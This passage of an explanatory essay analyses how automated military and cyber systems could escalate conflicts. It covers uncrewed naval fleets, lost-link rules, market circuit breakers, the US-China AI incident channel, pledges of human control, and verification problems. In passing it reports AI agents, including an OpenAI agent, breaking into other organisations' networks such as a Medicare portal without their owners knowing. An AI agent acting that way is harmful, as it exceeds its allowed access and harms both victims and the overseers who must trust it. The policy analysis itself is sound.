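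Shared servers cause the same problem without any deception. A commercial server may host hundreds of customers at one address, so an attack on a rogue agent's server could also take a bank offline. In the Medicare case, an automatic counterattack from Australia might have damaged computers in the United States, its closest military ally.

In 2014 the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden described an American project of this type, called MonsterMind, to Wired. He said it would detect incoming attacks and could fire back without human involvement, and that an attacker in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia. The US government has not confirmed his account. Even a carefully prepared countermeasure can affect many bystanders. That same year, Microsoft seized 22 internet domains from a company called No-IP, with a court's permission, to disrupt criminals who used them.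 By No-IP's count, about four million of its customers' addresses stopped working. Lawyers and a judge had reviewed the seizure beforehand, which would not be possible with an automatic counter-attack.

### Few controllers or many

If fewer companies and states controlled powerful AI, B could more easily find the right person to call, but there would not necessarily be fewer incidents. OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age. If the same agents had belonged to 100 companies, there might have been as many intrusions, with each company keeping its own logs and having its own view of when to tell the victim.

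In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues offer a general theory of three ways that interactions between many AI agents go wrong: miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal get in each other's way; conflict between agents with different goals; and collusion, in which agents cooperate against the interests of the people they affect. They also list conditions that make these failures more likely, including private information, unstable feedback and an inability to make credible promises. Agents that are safe individually can therefore form an unsafe group, as could happen with A's and B's separately tested fleets.

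The theory also explains why the number of controllers matters more than the number of agents. Miscoordination among agents with one controller is an engineering problem, because the controller can inspect all of them and change their instructions, whereas conflict between controllers requires negotiation. Ten controllers form 45 pairs and 20 form 190, although most of those pairs would have no reason for conflict.

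A large owner can also afford to investigate. OpenAI said in October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for further incidents, using around 7,000 specialised processors. Few small companies could afford this, and someone running a downloaded model at home would leave no central record to search.

When only a few companies own a technology, governments that use it depend on them. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his company's Starlink satellite service to waters near Sevastopol, where Ukraine wanted to attack Russian ships with naval drones. By his own account, he feared making the company complicit in a major escalation. His refusal meant that a private supplier decided how a state at war could use its own drones. For a related reason, Australian security agencies want American AI companies to train models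 in Australia, so that the government gains "access and influence". Those companies want changes to Australian copyright law, which they could seek in return.

If A had several suppliers, it could switch to another if one refused service or B sabotaged it. But each additional supplier needs secure systems and staff on call at night, and the least careful supplier may cause a crisis.

### Lessons from the spread of nuclear weapons

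Political scientists have had a similar argument about nuclear weapons. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan debated whether more nuclear states would make the world safer. Waltz thought a gradual spread might, because a state needs only a few surviving weapons to threaten unbearable damage, which gives any leader considering an attack reason to be careful. He expected new nuclear states to be as cautious as the old ones because the consequences of a mistake are obvious.

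Sagan replied that organisations, not perfectly rational states, control weapons. Officers may favour preventive war, follow routines that leave weapons exposed to attack, or hide accidents that would embarrass them. More nuclear states therefore mean more organisations that can fail, some of them under weak civilian control.

Waltz's argument applies poorly to private AI agents. Deterrence requires the victim to know whom to punish, and publicly attributing NotPetya took months. It also requires whoever controls the agent to fear punishment. The threat of punishment could not have deterred OpenAI from breaching the Medicare portal, because OpenAI did not know it was doing so. Sagan's argument fits better, because routines such as sending security notices to technical staff caused the delay in that case. However, AI incidents are mostly small and frequent, so companies can learn from them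 in a way that nuclear organisations cannot learn from wars.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if one state tried to build AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could start with spying and covert cyber attacks on the model's training, then attack power supplies and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Since every major power can do this to the others, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction" and think it already describes the position of the major powers. To make it more stable, they propose that states explain their escalation ladders in advance and build data centres away from cities.

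Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND dispute the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas this scheme depends on states attacking first to prevent a future danger. Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers in 2025, argues that states cannot observe one another's progress well enough, so they might miss a breakthrough that needs little computing power or attack a project that was no threat.

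If major powers expect covert cyber attacks on their AI projects, an insurer's AI agent that strays into the network of state B's main AI laboratory will look like the first step of sabotage by state A. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to keep advanced AI out of the hands of terrorists and rogue states, which would also reduce the number of suspects after such an incident. But sabotage works best against a few large data centres, and it cannot remove a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

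How long a few companies can keep control depends partly on how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed ones. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025, using an index that combined many tests, it put the average lag at about three months. The two estimates used different methods, so they do not prove that the gap narrowed, and both predate the models of 2026. They also compare only released models, whereas the agent in the Medicare portal ran on an unreleased one. If the lag were still three months, a closed model released on the day of that breach would have been matched by an open one at about the time OpenAI emailed Services Australia.

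## Ways to halt an automated clash

A and B each control only their own vessels, so neither could end a clash between their fleets just by switching off its own AI. A company that finds its AI agent in somebody else's network can do that. Before its vessels sail, A can limit what they may do. It can also try to agree with B on pauses, messages and promises. An agreement could achieve more than those limits, but only if B keeps it.

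### Limits set before the vessels sail

A could allow each vessel to attack only within a given area, for a given period or up to a given number of shots. Headquarters sets these limits in advance and the vessel applies them itself, so they still work when jamming has cut its link to headquarters.

Governments have long accepted such limits for mines, which explode without anyone choosing the victim. A 1907 Hague convention allows unanchored contact mines only if they become harmless no more than an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) requires at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup mechanism must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

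An area limit works only if the vessel calculates its position correctly. Suppose A's vessels may attack only within ten kilometres of A's coast. If B broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals that shift a vessel's calculated position by three kilometres, the vessel might fire at a ship 13 kilometres out, or hold fire against one eight kilometres out. B could also stay outside the line and fire missiles across it. A time limit has a similar weakness, since B can wait for the permission to expire.

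A cap on shots would stop the chain reactions described earlier from growing indefinitely. A cap of ten for the whole fleet requires the vessels to share a running count, but jamming would soon make that count wrong. A could instead permit ten vessels to fire one shot each and forbid the other 90 to attack. If B did the same, the two fleets could launch at most 20 automated attacks, however inaccurate their sensors were. But if B discovered A's cap, it could send ten cheap boats to draw the ten shots and attack afterwards. A would also have to exempt missile defence, or a vessel that had fired its one shot could not protect itself.

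### When a vessel loses contact

Every uncrewed vessel needs a rule for what to do when its link fails. The main choices are to return to port, hold position or continue the mission.

| Rule | What an isolated vessel does | What B could gain by jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Sails home without attacking | An undefended strait |
| Hold | Stays and fires only in self-defence | Freedom to sail past it or surround it |
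| Continue | Follows its last orders | Less, since the vessel can still attack |

Civilian drones commonly return home when they lose contact, and A might choose the same rule so that an isolated vessel cannot start a war. But B could then jam A's links to clear the strait without firing a shot, and land troops on the island port while A's vessels sail home. A's officers would know this, so they might take any loss of contact for the start of an invasion. If the vessels are set to continue their mission instead, B has less reason to jam them, but a vessel with a broken antenna might keep attacking after a ceasefire.

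In December 2011, Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone, possibly by exploiting the way it responded to lost contact. An Iranian engineer claimed that specialists had jammed the drone's control link and fed it false navigation signals, so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base. American officials blamed a malfunction, and no public evidence settles the matter.

A could mix the rules. If the 30 vessels nearest the port hold and the other 70 return, jamming no longer leaves the port undefended, and no isolated vessel will attack. A could also have every vessel return in peacetime, when a lost link is probably a fault, and switch to the mixed rule in a crisis. It would have to switch before the vessels lose contact, because headquarters cannot change the rule on a vessel already out of contact.

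### Market circuit breakers

After the flash crash, American regulators introduced trading pauses for individual shares that applied across exchanges. A trial that began in June 2010 stopped trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. From April 2013 the trial was replaced by a system of price bands known as limit up-limit down. Exchanges calculate a share's average price over the previous five minutes and prevent trades too far above or below it. If the best quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. The regulators also tightened the rules for halting the whole market.

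| Trigger | Limit | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a large company's share (above $3) | 5% from recent average | 5 minutes |
| Price of most other shares above $3 | 10% from recent average | 5 minutes |
| Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous close | 7% | 15 minutes |
| | 13% | 15 minutes |
| | 20% | Rest of the day |

The bands widen for some shares near the end of the day, and the two 15-minute halts do not apply after 3:25 pm.

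A price band limits the price of a single trade even if no pause follows. A could limit its own replies in the same way, for example to 80 per cent of the force its sensors measure. If the sensors overestimate by 20 per cent, A answers each attack with 0.96 times the attack's true force. But if B answers with 1.2 times the force of each attack, each exchange is about 1.15 times as forceful as the last and the clash still grows. A would have to limit its replies to less than about 70 per cent of the measured force to make the clash die out.

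Pauses have a mixed record. In March 2020 the 7 per cent fall halted American markets on four days, and the index did not reach the 13 per cent threshold on any of them. China introduced a similar scheme in January 2016, under which a 5 per cent fall halted trading for 15 minutes and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the scheme. Many analysts thought that investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped, which economists call a magnet effect. A navy that expects a compulsory pause in one minute would similarly have a reason to fire within that minute.

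### A pause without an exchange

No exchange could halt both fleets, so A and B would each have to trust the other to keep an agreed pause. Without that trust, a pause will last only if each side is better off keeping it even if the other breaks it.

If A adopts split authority, its vessels must wait for headquarters to approve an attack on a ship. With the figures used earlier, this cuts the chance of a mistaken shot in a 30-day crisis from 26 per cent to about 0.3 per cent, provided headquarters rejects 99 in 100 mistakes. If a mistaken shot leads to fighting in which A loses ten vessels, the rule saves A about 2.6 vessels on average. However, waiting may also mean that A loses more vessels if B launches a real surprise attack. If it would lose eight more, and the chance of such an attack is 10 per cent, the added loss is 0.8 vessels on average, so A gains from the rule even if B has no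 similar rule.

If A puts the chance of a surprise attack above about 32 per cent, it is better off dropping the rule. A self-imposed pause is therefore most likely to fail when war looks closest. A can make the pause last longer by reducing its losses from waiting. If better missile defences cut those losses from eight vessels to three, A gains from the rule until the chance of attack reaches about 85 per cent.

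### Hotlines and encounters at sea

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to send, decode and translate. In 1963 the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link. President Johnson used it in June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, during the Six-Day War. He told Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to help the ship, so Soviet leaders did not have to guess why the aircraft had taken off.

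A hotline is useful only if someone with authority answers it. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft in April 2001, senior Chinese officials did not take American diplomats' calls for hours. China's defence minister also declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In the strait, the fleets could exchange 15 replies in 30 seconds, before either leader reached the telephone. A hotline could help before the first shot, or after a built-in limit interrupted the firing.

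The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972 to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies. It forbids simulated attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and requires ships that shadow others to keep a safe distance, though it does not specify the distance. The navies exchange information about incidents through their attachés and review the agreement at regular meetings. It binds only two countries and did not end deliberate risk-taking; in February 1988, Soviet warships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. But the rules gave captains a common standard, and the meetings gave officers a way to raise complaints outside a crisis.

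In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on this model, under which states would share information about how they deploy military systems that use machine learning. He suggests it could build on existing talks between the United States and China about maritime incidents. Neither side would have to give up a weapon, which makes the agreement easier to accept but limits what it can prevent.

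Such an agreement for the strait would have to turn good seamanship into instructions for software. A captain can usually recognise a mock attack, but programmers would need to define one. For a vessel with fixed missile tubes, which point at whatever is ahead, the definition would have to be based on speed, course and distance rather than aim. The agreement could also require vessels to signal when they have lost contact with headquarters, much as ships that cannot manoeuvre show two red lights. B would then know that nobody was directing the vessel, but also which vessels were easiest to seize.

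### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China have tried for several years to set up an emergency channel for AI. They held their first high-level talks on its dangers in California in 2023. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time of those talks, told the newspaper that Chinese officials see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". In the spring of 2026, alarm in both capitals over Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities, revived the idea of an emergency channel.

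On 25 September 2026, during President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI", or super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI. The Chinese version, also quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to "AI incidents". The next exchange was due by November according to the American text, and in November according to the Chinese one. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that neither side specified which incidents would justify using the channel, when it would open or what information they would share.

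There has been little visible progress since then. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place as a separate meeting, or whether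 the channel is operating.

Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* described what such a channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said the US and Chinese governments would each first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then need a threshold for notifying each other, and technical staff to handle the messages. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

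If every intrusion met the threshold, routine notices could bury an urgent one, since OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. But a high threshold would exclude a small intrusion that looks like preparation for war, such as the one at B's port authority. Governments also cannot use the channel to share what they do not yet know, and Australia learned of the Medicare breach only after 83 days.

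A mistaken shot by a naval vessel may not count as an AI incident, since most of the specialists' examples concern cyber operations and research accidents. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said, though, that anything affecting nuclear command and control should reach both leaders quickly. If the United States and China want the channel to cover their navies, they will probably have to say so and connect it to officers who can order ships to stop.

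### Promises of human control

Governments have also promised to keep people in charge of certain decisions. The promises below differ in what they cover and who made them, and none is a treaty.

| Commitment | What it covers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear policy review, 2022 | Human involvement in actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions | National policy that a later administration can change |
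| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Two states; does not cover early warning or conventional weapons |
| Trump-Xi understanding, 2026 | Human involvement in "major" military operations | Two states; "major" has no public definition |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Testing, training, oversight and the ability to switch off faulty systems | About 60 states, without China or Russia |
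| UN General Assembly resolution 79/62, 2024 | Further consultations on autonomous weapons | A recommendation to states |

The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review has the broadest wording on human control of nuclear weapons. It commits the United States to keeping a person involved in every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France adopted versions of this commitment later that year. "Informing" could cover a warning system or a program that ranks options, but the statement that Presidents Biden and Xi made in Peru in November 2024 mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, told ChinaTalk that he would not call the statement an agreement, because it consists of the same sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting.

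Some reports make the statement sound stronger than it is. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Chris McGuire, another former official who worked on the policy, told ChinaTalk that this common reading is "profoundly wrong", since he expects AI to greatly improve early warning. Four of the nine states with nuclear weapons have made these pledges. Whether any of the other five has made a comparable promise depends on how vague a statement one counts.

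Bessent described the newest promise on 20 November 2026, after the Shenzhen summit, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general. It says Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Neither side has explained how the promise will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

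Read literally, Bessent's promise would not prevent a clash in the strait. A single vessel firing at a patrol boat would hardly count as a major operation. A person could also launch a major operation, as the promise requires, and then let 100 vessels choose their own targets.

Under the Political Declaration, which the United States launched in 2023, states should be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The Declaration is not legally binding and does not specify how quickly a system must respond, or what should happen if jamming blocks the order to stop. An early draft included human control of nuclear decisions, but the version that states endorsed from November 2023 left this out.

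UN resolutions involve more states but commit them to less. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations on autonomous weapons. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. In 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, which the United States and Russia opposed. Neither resolution is legally binding, even on the states that voted for it.

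### The November 2026 weapons conference

Supporters of binding law had hoped that the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), held in Geneva in November 2026, would mandate treaty negotiations. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating rules for weapons that can kill without human control. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them could block the proposal.

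UN talks on autonomous weapons ended before dawn on 21 November with a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, as quoted from the Guardian in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The work should finish by 2028. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that, according to diplomats, Russia's procedural objections had earlier forced some formal sessions to be cancelled. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the outcome an important achievement after more than ten years of talks. Brazil's ambassador was less satisfied, saying "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

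The conference therefore committed governments to more talks and placed no new limit on any weapon. Some observers want willing states to negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did. Such a treaty could have strict rules because opponents would not need to agree to them. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would not bind the countries whose fleets are most likely to meet in a crisis. It might still influence those countries by making such weapons harder to sell or to station on an ally's territory.

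### Why these promises are hard to check

Even a binding treaty would need a way to detect cheating. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles. The two looked alike from outside, but a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. AI has no equivalent measurement, and researchers' methods for working out what a neural network does from its internal structure do not yet give results that all experts would accept.

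A more basic problem for inspectors in the strait is that software can be changed after they examine it. Suppose A promises that only headquarters can order an attack, and B's experts inspect the software on Monday and confirm this. A could install a different version on Tuesday without changing anything B can see. A also has a good reason to refuse the inspection, since it would show B how to deceive A's vessels.

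Physical limits are easier to check. Suppose A promises to carry no more than two missiles per vessel but secretly puts more on ten of its 100 vessels. If inspectors open the launchers of 20 vessels chosen at random, they have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. The limit would reduce the damage if the firing rules were bad, though inspections would not show who may fire the missiles. A could still reload after the inspectors left, so they would need to be able to return at short notice.

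Advice is harder to regulate than launch authority because, as with Agent Network, software could narrow the options a president sees without breaking any promise of human control. Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of American nuclear forces as saying in March that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to his command's mission. It warns that their speed could weaken human oversight of both decisions and the plans behind them, a problem that automation bias would make worse.

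The Arms Control Association wants nuclear-armed states to discuss automated "firebreaks", controls inside command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak could stop a program from transmitting a launch order, but stopping the program from giving bad advice would be much harder, because engineers would have to specify in advance which advice is dangerous. Moving away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation, which the Association also recommends, would give leaders more time to question that advice.

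Each side may also gain by breaking a promise. Suppose A and B both pledge that a person will approve every attack. The table gives the number of vessels each would expect to lose in a crisis, with A's losses first.

| | B keeps the pledge | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the pledge | 5 and 5 | 20 and 2 |
| A breaks it | 2 and 20 | 15 and 15 |

Each side loses fewer vessels by breaking the pledge, whatever the other does. Both therefore break it and lose 15 each, although they would have lost only five each by keeping it. This differs from the earlier example, in which A gained by waiting for headquarters even if B did not, because here the side that shoots first gains much more. Inspections could help only if they caught a violation before the shooting started. Keeping the pledge would be the better choice for A, whatever B did, if A could protect its fleet well enough to lose six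 vessels rather than 20 when only B breaks the pledge, and if mistakes by A's own machines raised its losses from two to seven when only A does.
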